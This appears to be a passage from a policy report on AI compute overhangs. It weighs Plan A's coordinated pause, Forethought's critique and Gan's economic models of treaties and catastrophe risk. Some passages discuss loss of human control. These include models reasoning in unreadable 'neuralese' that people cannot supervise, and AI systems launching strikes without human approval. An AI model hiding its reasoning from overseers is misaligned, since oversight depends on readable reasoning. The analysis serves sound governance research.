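Chinese developers have kept publishing better methods under the export controls. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had modified to meet the American export rules. The final run of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek used a design that activates only part of the network for each word, a more compact form of the model's working memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek developed some of these methods itself. Of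 the 17 methods Barnett listed for the model, five came from DeepSeek's own researchers, though he suspects that developers cite their own work too readily.

The elevenfold difference exaggerates the gain. In the debate over *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Shah noted that the big Llama 3.1 model had a reputation for using extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The GPU-hours also cover only the final run, not the experiments behind it. The number of chips DeepSeek used to make its gains was also not small by research standards. Josephson points out that its most valuable methods work best at scale, and a run of 2.8 million GPU-hours is itself large.

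A shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but no one can observe how fast it would have progressed with unlimited chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers with far more hardware could adopt them. Similarly, when a worldwide limit on hardware ended, labs could apply any efficiency gains found during it to all the hardware that became available.

### When AI systems do the research

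Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas they don't increase the number of human researchers. If a lab can run 10,000 AI researchers and the compute each one needs falls 3x a year, it can run 90,000 after two years with no new chips.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether such a loop could sustain itself, meaning that AI systems alone could make AI progress accelerate with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A hardware freeze would create nearly this situation. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On their calibration, progress would accelerate only if each one-point gain on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9 percent and rising. At 9 percent, progress under a freeze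 would continue but slow down.

The 9 percent figure is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the threshold could change. The loop weakens if experiments or training runs become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of the loop, omits these bottlenecks. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if software alone can drive such an acceleration, hardware constraints do not affect how quickly AI becomes extremely powerful.

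According to Epoch AI's newsletter, an explosion of this kind is less likely than not, because better methods seem to depend on growing training runs, but there is roughly a 15 percent chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold) of software progress in a year. That gain would be about 15,000 times as large as the 6.8-fold hardware overhang left by a two-year cap, and a freeze on chips or power would do little to prevent it once the automated researchers were running.

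## What happens if software is paused while compute keeps growing?

A government that fears a takeoff driven by better methods might prefer to hold back those methods and let hardware keep growing. The most detailed proposal for doing this is Plan A, described in *AI 2040*, which was released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but can delay it until the world is ready.

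Plan A risks building up a much larger overhang than any limit considered so far. Forethought, a research organisation sympathetic to the plan, estimates in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that takeoff would run about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Both figures depend on a doubtful assumption about how compute affects speed, but takeoff is still several times faster under more cautious assumptions.

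### How the deal would work

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. It expects superintelligence in 2030 without such a deal and in 2040 with it. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it works in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They also trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5 percent of them. All of these chips then go into data centres that inspectors from the other country can audit.

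Companies keep training models there under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, the governments stop raising it. For the next several years they use huge numbers of these systems, inside closely guarded data centres, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. If they succeed, development resumes in about 2040.

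Compute keeps growing for the whole period. Forethought quotes the plan's projection that compute will grow by a factor of 5 a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, nations hold growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits.

The rules for software are stricter. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and a joint body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A company that has to give its discoveries to competitors has less reason to pay for research, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage. The group does not expect research to stop, since solving alignment will produce some better methods, so "pausing software" here means slowing its progress a great deal.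 According to a commenter on the group's announcement, one of the plan's developers has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing because compulsory publication would not be enough.

### Why the group prefers to scale through hardware

If a government runs a secret AI programme outside the deal, it can copy the open effort's algorithms but doesn't benefit from its chips. In one branch of the scenario, such a programme has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the open effort is 200 times larger. If the open effort became ten times more productive by adding chips, the secret programme would gain nothing, but if the improvement came from better algorithms, the secret programme could copy them and gain almost as much.

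The choice also affects how easily people can supervise the models. A developer with plenty of compute can reach a given capability with a very large model that reasons in readable words, while one with little compute may have to use a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. Forethought accepts that scaling through compute is probably safer for this reason, and calls it "a big deal".

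The AI Futures Project doubts that a total standstill would last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He thinks a deal that might last a decade or two should produce something useful in that time. Growing compute is also meant to make the deal popular, since the scenario gives every American a dividend whose value rises with compute production. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is "not exactly de-growthers".

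### The dry tinder objection

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that halts an approaching fire at its gates, then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. The fire stands for a software-driven takeoff, and the tinder for everything that would speed it up if the deal failed, above all the data centres the two countries had built in the meantime.

Plan A meets almost every condition for a dangerous overhang. Chips would be abundant, so software would be the binding input. The chips would be connected and running, and developers would have years of practice with large runs. Developers could restore the restricted input very quickly because the forbidden methods would already be public.

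Published but forbidden methods are a second stockpile, which Forethought's multipliers leave out because they cover only compute. More companies and countries would also own enough hardware during the 2030s to start their own takeoff, which raises the chance that one of them tries. A government that suspected a rival of preparing to do so would be tempted to go first.

The multipliers come from two steps. Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year add 2.1 orders by the start of 2033, or roughly 100 times as much compute. One more year at that rate and six at 0.2 add another 1.9, for a second factor of about 100, so by 2040 the stock is about 10,000 times its 2030 level. Forethought then takes from the AI Futures Project the estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times faster. If K is the factor by which compute has grown, the factor m by which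 takeoff speeds up is

$$m = 5^{\log_{10} K} \approx K^{0.7}$$

For K = 100 this gives 5 × 5 = 25. For K = 10,000 it gives 625, which Forethought rounds to 600. A takeoff that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Someone who thinks a takeoff is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone loses little if it also becomes faster. But for someone who expects compute shortages to prevent a takeoff and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, the accumulated compute could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Epoch AI's newsletter judged such a takeoff less likely than not. People who share that view should give the objection a lot of weight, though they also have less reason to want Plan A.

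### How far to trust the multipliers

During a takeoff, AI systems do the research and run on the same chips as the experiments, so ten times the compute supports ten times as many researchers and ten times as many experiments. If none of this work overlapped or had to wait, progress would be ten times faster. An estimate of five times faster allows for some duplication but is still close to the top of the plausible range.

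Other analysts assume a smaller speedup. In an economic model that also starts from Plan A, Li Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Neither number comes from a measured takeoff, because none has happened. The evidence on whether labs can substitute compute for researchers is also too weak to show which number is more accurate.

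Some work also takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many machines a lab has. For example, testing how a model behaves over a month of use takes a month. If steps like this made up 5 percent of a one-year takeoff, no amount of compute could shorten the takeoff to less than about 18 days. The table shows how long a one-year takeoff would last under each assumption.

| How compute affects speed | Collapse in 2033 (100x compute) | Collapse in 2040 (10,000x compute) |
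|---|---|---|
| 5x faster for each tenfold increase | 25x, about two weeks | 625x, about 14 hours |
| 3.2x faster for each tenfold increase | 10x, about five weeks | 100x, under four days |
| 5x faster, but 5 percent of the work takes fixed time | 11x, about a month | 19x, under three weeks |

The fixed-time steps matter little in 2033 but a great deal in 2040. The claim that a takeoff could finish in a day is therefore the weakest part of the argument, because a lab would have to get around every such step at once. A takeoff of a few weeks is consistent with all three assumptions and would still leave governments little time to respond.

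The growth in compute is just as uncertain. If the stock grew 2.6 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated for late 2026, it would grow 17.6 times in three years, and a collapse in 2033 would speed up takeoff about 7 times instead of 25. Over a decade, the same growth rate would give slightly more than 10,000 times as much compute, but AI chips are unlikely to get enough power for that. If efficiency improves 1.4 times a year for ten years, chips will do about 29 times as much work per watt, so 10,000 times the compute would need about 345 times the power. Even starting from the roughly 100 gigawatts that AI may use at the end of 2027, that is about ten times the world's present electricity output.

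The AI Futures Project reaches such totals by assuming that robots will build power plants and factories very quickly. When a commenter asked whether shortages of power, memory and factory equipment would prevent this, the group replied that they would slow growth, but not enough to rule out its projections. Without the robot boom, the stock of compute would grow by far less than 10,000 times by 2040, and the jump would be far smaller too.

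### The threat to destroy data centres

The AI Futures Project knew of the problem before it published, because Forethought's critic had raised it in comments on a draft. Its proposed remedy is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If one government broke the deal, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the offender's data centres. An earlier proposal, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, rests on a similar threat.

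The threat is meant to deter a breach. If a breach happens anyway, carrying out the threat would remove most of the overhang before anyone could use it. Forethought doubts that this would work, for three reasons.

One is detection. Data centres are hard to miss, but inspectors also have to know what the chips inside them are doing. If a takeoff lasts two weeks, inspectors who need several days to confirm a breach may be too late. The country in breach might also keep its best models and methods after losing the machines, which would give it an advantage in the race to rebuild.

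The response must also be complete within days at most. It becomes more complicated when a third power reaches the frontier. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could no longer stop a European breach without help from China, its main rival.

Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here that fear makes the threat less credible, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. If the United States broke the deal, China could carry out the threat, and both countries would lose their data centres, or it could join the race, and both would keep them.

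Mutual destruction would also leave China relatively weaker. Under Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of compute in 2040, China has 20 percent and everyone else has 45 percent. The countries also keep some chips in storage, out of reach of the threat, in their pre-deal proportions of 80, 8 and 12 percent. If only the stored chips survived, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would have to bomb the chip factories too, and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would mean destroying most of both economies. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded Washington to loosen export controls on its chips, and expects much stronger pressure against a strike of this kind.

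Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems launch the strike without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could trigger a strike that destroys most of the world's industry, and nobody could call it off. The two governments would also need to trust an AI system with this decision years before they finished making AI trustworthy.

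### Hardware first or software first?

Forethought proposes the reverse, in which governments would ban the building of new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. Much less compute would accumulate, so a breach would be less rewarding and less dangerous. Forethought also argues that this plan is more flexible. A government that starts by allowing software progress can later allow more hardware if it finds that it cannot make efficient models safe. If it started by allowing hardware growth, it would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course, which it would be very reluctant to do.

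The argument from flexibility is only partly right. A late switch to hardware would be slow, as Forethought acknowledges. It is also easier for a government to shut down a data centre than to withdraw a better algorithm that researchers already know. Methods can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, so scaling slowly through software would require limits on research too, making it one of the proposals that restrict both hardware and research.

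Forethought suggests partial answers to the leak problem. Governments could favour methods that help only at very large scale, which a small programme could not use, and could match software to particular chips so that it ran badly on others. Much past progress has come from methods that help only at scale, which makes the first idea more plausible, but it is difficult to identify such methods in advance. Forethought is undecided between the two routes but leans towards starting with software.

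The replies are divided. A reader of Forethought's essay thinks that scaling through software would be meaningfully worse, and that good enough compute verification would resolve most doubts about the destruction threat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who prefers compute limits, argues that heavy chip restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years, even with algorithms still improving.

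Another commenter would go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, including the machines that print them. If the deal then broke down, the commenter expects rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate again. The commenter doubts that regulators could do more than halve the pace of algorithmic progress, because they would have to judge ambiguous research papers one by one, whereas inspectors can count factories and chips.

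The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is that a secret programme with 100,000 chips would be a major power in a world without data centres, rather than the minor nuisance it would be in a world full of them. Over a decade, the programme might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 and approach full automation of AI research while everyone else had stopped. The commenter answered that it would also lack the robots and factories needed to turn a clever model into military power. That is a reasonable point, and the comparison depends on more than the size of the overhang. Under Plan A, a breach would be fast but would have to start from within a heavily watched stock of chips. If governments dismantled the supply chain, a breach would be slow, but there would be few legal competitors to keep up with it.

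The choice also depends on how long the deal has to last. Plan A allows the pause to continue if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's overall view is that they will not solve it in time. If compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, each further year of the pause adds about 60 percent to the compute that would be available if the deal collapsed.

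### How compute growth shortens the time to respond

Forethought's multipliers describe what happens after a deal fails. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November, Gan (2026) asks how long a deal can hold while compute grows. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it that both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Gan then asks how long the leader would have, at any date, to notice and respond if the follower secretly resumed improving its AI.

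The follower can advance in two ways, by copying the leader and by doing its own research. Copying is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. In Gan's example it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close once the leader has stopped. If research speeds stay constant, the time to catch up is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

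G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A pause keeps G fixed. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a doubles every year. Starting from 12 months, the formula gives about 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates as AI improves, gives 8.61 and 5.74. After two years, the leader still appears as far ahead as before but has less than half as much time to react.

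The two countries can offset the shorter time by both paying for more monitoring. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the deal, 3.2 if it breaks the deal and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that is caught cheating in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. Inspectors with 12 months need to make only about 0.032 findings a month to reach that chance, and inspectors with half the time need twice that rate.

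Monitoring at a rate of 0.032 costs each country 0.86 in Gan's units, and the cost rises in proportion to the rate. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept monitoring that costs more than that.

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying (below 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
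| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the two governments could still deter a breach, but neither would think the deal worthwhile.

Gan considers two ways to extend the deal, shared safety research and cheaper monitoring. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify that too, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan represents this by cutting the assumed risk of catastrophe under the deal from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, and cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model doesn't cover what happens after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a breach could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

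The time to respond shrinks because compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the deal lasts only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the time to respond would stay the same for the whole pause, which supports Forethought's case for restricting hardware. An overhang can therefore do harm even if nobody ever uses it, because governments have to pay for more and more monitoring to guard against it.

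### What Gan's dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs, catastrophe risks and monitoring costs to illustrate the model, and acknowledges that some of them aren't based on evidence. In the model, findings are always true and public, the other country's response time is fixed at 12 months, and compute grows at a set rate whatever governments or companies do. The results in months are therefore useful for comparing policies, but not for forecasting how long a treaty would last.

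The result depends most on the assumed catastrophe risks. When Gan replaces the mild assumed risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovers a breach would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so the threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the deal then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought sees the same weakness in the destruction threat, although restarting a programme is far less drastic than bombing a rival's industry.

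Monitoring in this model can also deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At the lowest monitoring rate that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan treats the moment when the follower overtakes the frozen leader as decisive. In the example, though, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after its scheduled restart, so the breach matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

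The model has mixed implications for Plan A. The plan's main pause comes in the second half of the 2030s, when compute is supposed to grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, compared with 4 in Gan's example. On the simple formula, the response time would then take about four years to fall to 6.89 months, not much less than the five years the pause should last. But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, because published research removes much of America's lead in methods and China's compute rises to more than half of America's. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for any deal at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. Between countries equal in both compute and capability, a deal lasts until month 12.4 if a breach needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, and never begins if a six-month lead is enough.

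Forethought has a different objection to this levelling: if the deal collapses, China could win the race that follows and concentrate power in a single dictator. The levelling makes Plan A attractive to Beijing, but it also gives each government less time to react if the other breaks the deal.

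## Is a late jump more dangerous than steady growth?

A pause that ends in a jump is probably less safe than one that ends in steady growth, but it can still be safer than no pause. The outcome depends mainly on whether developers use the waiting time for safety research that works, and on how much more dangerous AI development becomes when it speeds up. Nobody has seen a jump of this kind, so the last premise of the overhang objection rests on arguments and on economic models with assumed inputs.

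### The case for gradual growth

Time is most useful just before AI becomes very dangerous. AI Impacts argues that by then researchers have stronger models to study, people know better what a dangerous system looks like, and governments may be more ready to act. A jump removes months from that stage and leaves extra months earlier, when they are less useful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects safety research to advance at a moderate pace until developers have a system that matches all human abilities, because until then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for its faults and use it as a research assistant. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly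 the earlier pace. He therefore recommends developing such a system quickly, then pausing briefly before general deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his view, a pause years earlier would come at a stage when extra time helps safety research less.

Bostrom also lists overhang among 14 ways a pause could backfire. In his account, the advance after the pause would be explosive, and the world would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

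Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. His models do not test the overhang claim, because the risk of a launch in them falls as safety work advances but does not depend on how fast capability rose beforehand. The models also count only the interests of people alive today, who continue to die of disease and old age during a delay. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would accept longer delays.

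How much society would adapt to AI during a pause depends on what the pause stops. AI Impacts distinguishes stopping training from stopping deployment, and thinks society adapts to AI mostly by using it widely. A cap on training leaves today's models in use, so schools, courts and employers would keep adjusting to them. But they would get no practice with the next generation of models before several generations arrived together.

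A limit also uses up the leaders' advantage. While the leading labs wait at a cap, others catch up, so more companies are ready to start a large run on the day it ends. Each then has less time for testing before a competitor overtakes it. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner pausing to use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but a cap could use up the lead before there was a system that needed that work. The leaders would lose less of their hardware advantage, because the companies with the most data centres would still own them when the cap ended.

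### What a pause trades away

Even if labs fully catch up after a pause, no milestone arrives earlier than it would have without one. Suppose a government stops frontier training throughout 2027 and 2028, and labs then immediately return to the old trend line. A capability due in early 2029 still arrives in early 2029, and anything due during the pause arrives later. People spend those two years with the models of 2026 instead of the better ones they would otherwise have had.

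If catch-up is only partial, they also gain time overall. With T and λ again standing for the length of the pause and the share of the lost time that labs recover, later milestones arrive (1 − λ)T late. The pause provides T months with the old models and removes λT months with stronger ones. If a month with the stronger models is worth v times as much for safety, the net gain in useful time is

$$N = T\,(1 - \lambda v)$$

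The pause is better if v, the value of a month with stronger models relative to a month with weaker ones, is below 1/λ, where λ is the fraction of the lost time that labs recover. If labs recover half the lost time, gradual growth is better only if a month with stronger models is worth more than twice as much. If they recover all of it, gradual growth is better if stronger models offer any advantage. Nobody has measured λ or v, and the formula leaves out the danger of the jump itself.

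*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, disputes the objection on similar grounds. It argues that anyone who calls a pause harmful because of the overhang must believe both that most progress on making AI safe will come from models close to superhuman, and that the rebound will be so fast that researchers end up knowing less at each level of capability. The essay disputes only the second belief. Many people who hold the first also expect the final stretch before superhuman AI to last only a couple of years even without a pause. For them, a pause takes away much working time only if labs can use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If building and learning take as long as the final stretch would have taken, researchers lose no time.

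One reader replied that a three-year pause would lead to runs 32,000 times larger, multiplying a 64-fold gain from three generations of chips by an equal gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The jump would be much smaller than that. Labs would apply better algorithms throughout the pause, and the 40 percent yearly improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI reports compounds to about 2.7-fold in three years, not 64-fold. The world's total compute would still grow about 18-fold at its 2026 rate, which is a large step, and the reader's point that large steps are risky does not depend on the exact figure.

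The guarantee that no milestone comes early fails if the pause itself raises investment. Another reader of the essay suggested that a cap could do this by reducing the lead of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would give new companies a reason to spend heavily and race them when the cap ends. Bostrom adds that a campaign for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between them. The essay predicts the opposite, with less money for chips and research and fewer people entering the field. This is more likely under a broad halt than under a cap on frontier runs, because a cap would let AI companies keep their paying customers.

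If the limit lasts, labs never get to use the overhang. But AI Impacts notes that monitoring runs above a fixed threshold gets harder as the total supply of compute grows. After four years of growth at the 2026 rate, a run at the threshold would take up about one forty-sixth of the share of the world's compute that it did at the start, so far more owners could attempt one unnoticed. A stable limit therefore postpones the danger of a jump but gets harder to maintain, and a failure after ten years would be worse than one after two.

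Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, deny that gradual growth offers much protection. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's compute could soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster successors run, so using all available hardware would not keep change slow. They also think that making AIs smarter does not teach anyone how to give them reliable aims. If they are right, a month with stronger models is worth little more than a month with today's, and a pause loses little even if progress fully catches up afterward. Their position conflicts with Bostrom's, who expects practical gains from studying a real system. The evidence so far cannot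 settle which is right, because no such system exists.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Economists have compared a late jump with steady growth by separating two kinds of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines state hazard as the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard as the danger per unit of advance, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk", according to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021).

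Gan adds both kinds of danger over the whole climb to more capable AI. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control, is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A total of 1.386, for example, corresponds to 75 percent.

If a lab takes twice as long to make the same capability gains, the total state hazard doubles because people live with each model for twice as long. The total step hazard stays the same because the lab takes the same steps. So by this accounting, slowing down increases the total hazard unless people use the extra time to make the models safer.

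Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. One reason, which they gave in a 2024 draft, is that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. They study the long-run pace of growth, so their conclusion does not show that a jump after a pause is safe.

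### A pause while compute keeps growing

In Gan's scenario, capability runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. As in Gan's other preprint, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute.

Suppose the lab stops improving its models for 12 months at the start, while its stock of chips keeps growing. When it resumes, it has four times the compute and works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. This speedup falls to about 1.35 times by the end of the climb, because the extra compute counts for less as the stock grows. The climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18 and ends 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The upper half of the capability scale, where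 most of the danger lies, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

If safety research achieves nothing, the pause changes the total hazard by

$$\Delta H = \delta\,h(F_*) - \int_{F_*}^{1} s(F)\,\tau(F)\,h(F)\,dF, \qquad s(F) = \frac{C}{C + e^{\gamma t(F)}}$$

The first term is the exposure added during the pause, which is the pause's length δ times h, the monthly state hazard of the model that the lab holds at level F*. The second term is the exposure saved afterwards. Without the pause, the lab would have spent time τ(F) per unit of capability at each higher level F, and s(F) is the share of that time it now saves. In the formula for s(F), t(F) is the month in which a lab at full speed reaches level F, and γ is the monthly growth in research speed from more compute, about 0.058. C measures the research that the pause postponed. For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1, so the lab saves half the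 time at the lowest level and about a quarter at the highest.

Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the total hazard, a small amount because the first model is not very dangerous. Crossing faster removes 0.201. The total hazard therefore falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent. This reduction comes entirely from the overhang. If compute had not grown during the pause, the lab would have resumed at its old speed and the risk would have been about 76 percent.

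The result depends on when the pause starts. The table applies Gan's equation to a 12-month pause at several dates, still assuming that safety research achieves nothing.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 75% |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74% |
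| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 17 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 97% |

If a pause starts at month 12.8, the risk added by waiting equals the risk saved by crossing the remaining levels faster. Any later pause raises the total risk. A lab that stops at month 17 keeps a very dangerous model in use for a year and has few levels left to cross faster. This result also depends on danger rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, any pause would raise the risk, because people would be exposed for more months in total.

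### If speed itself adds danger

Gan's favourable result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. A lab that moves twice as fast then faces twice the monthly danger from new steps for half as long, so the total stays the same. This assumption rules out most of what critics of overhangs fear. If developers in a hurry skip finding faults in one system before they build the next, each step is more dangerous at high speed.

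Trammell and Aschenbrenner identify the same condition. In a passage of their paper quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that running risky experiments sooner does not change their total danger unless danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth adds to transition risk. Gan cites them on this point and calls it the overhang worry.

Gan doesn't calculate how steep the rise must be to reverse the result, but the scenario's numbers allow an estimate. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger from new steps, while the path without a pause still carries a 75 percent risk. The faster climb after a 12-month pause at the start then adds about 0.29 to the step hazard. That outweighs the hazard the pause removes, so the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78 percent. The pause breaks even when doubling the speed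 roughly triples the monthly danger.

A threefold rise is not hard to imagine. If testing a model takes a fixed number of weeks, a lab moving twice as fast may have to start training each model before it has finished testing the previous one. A fault could then pass into several generations before anyone noticed it. But the lab might use its larger stock of chips to run more tests at the same time. There is no record of AI catastrophes at different speeds of progress, so we can't use one to estimate how speed affects risk.

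### If safety research works

A lab would normally make some use of a pause. In one version of Gan's pause, the lab moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work, which then goes about 2.2 times as fast as usual. What the lab learns reduces both kinds of danger in every later model. The table compares this pause with one in which safety research achieves nothing. The column for proportional danger and the figure of 15 percent follow Gan's results, and the other figures extend the same calculation. All of them assume a 12-month pause at or near the start.

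| Probability of catastrophe (75% without a pause) | Old pace afterwards, no jump | Jump, danger proportional to speed | Jump, doubled speed quadruples danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Safety research works as well as Gan assumes | 15% | 20% | 24% |

In the lower row, the jump makes the outcome worse, mainly because a faster climb leaves fewer months for further safety research. But it cancels only 5 to 9 of the 60 points that the pause would otherwise gain. The result depends far more on whether safety research works than on whether there is a jump. Even when danger is assumed to rise more steeply with speed, the pause stops helping only if safety research is about a twentieth as productive as Gan assumes.

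The comparison also tests the claim that safety research needs stronger models. Gan looked for the best date for a 12-month pause if the lab returned to its old pace afterwards. The best date was the start if research was equally productive at every stage. This held even if research became three times as productive by the end of the climb, because early knowledge protects every later model. The best date moved to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learned early also stopped applying to later models. Even then, pausing at that date cut the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 at the start.

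Bostrom prefers a later pause for two reasons missing from Gan's scenario. He expects safety research to briefly speed up far more than threefold once the most capable system exists. He also imagines the pause happening before the developer deploys that system widely. Late pauses in Gan's scenario are so risky because the model stays in general use, and keeping a model confined for a year should be much less dangerous. A government that wanted Bostrom's kind of pause would have to restrict deployment as well as training, because a cap on the size of training runs still allows companies to release whatever they have already trained.

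### Which inputs are judgements

None of the scenario's main numbers was measured. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month climb, the 75 percent risk, and the estimate that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if independent assessors had to approve each company's safety. Gan treats that approval regime as a 12-month delay and works backwards from the 40 percent figure to find how productive safety research must be. The lower row of the table therefore assumes that delay helps a great deal, so it is not independent evidence that delay helps.

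Gan chose the remaining inputs for illustration, including the equal split between state and step hazard on the path without a pause. If all the danger came from states, the 12-month pause with useless safety research would cut the risk by about 10 points instead of 4.7. If it all came from steps, in proportion to speed, the pause would not change the risk. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes from the upper half of the capability scale, and the basic calculation leaves out any danger after the climb ends.

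Gan's lab probably gains compute too quickly for the conditions of late 2026. Its compute quadruples in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.6. At the lower rate, the lab would resume about 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast, which would reduce both the exposure saved and any extra danger from speed.

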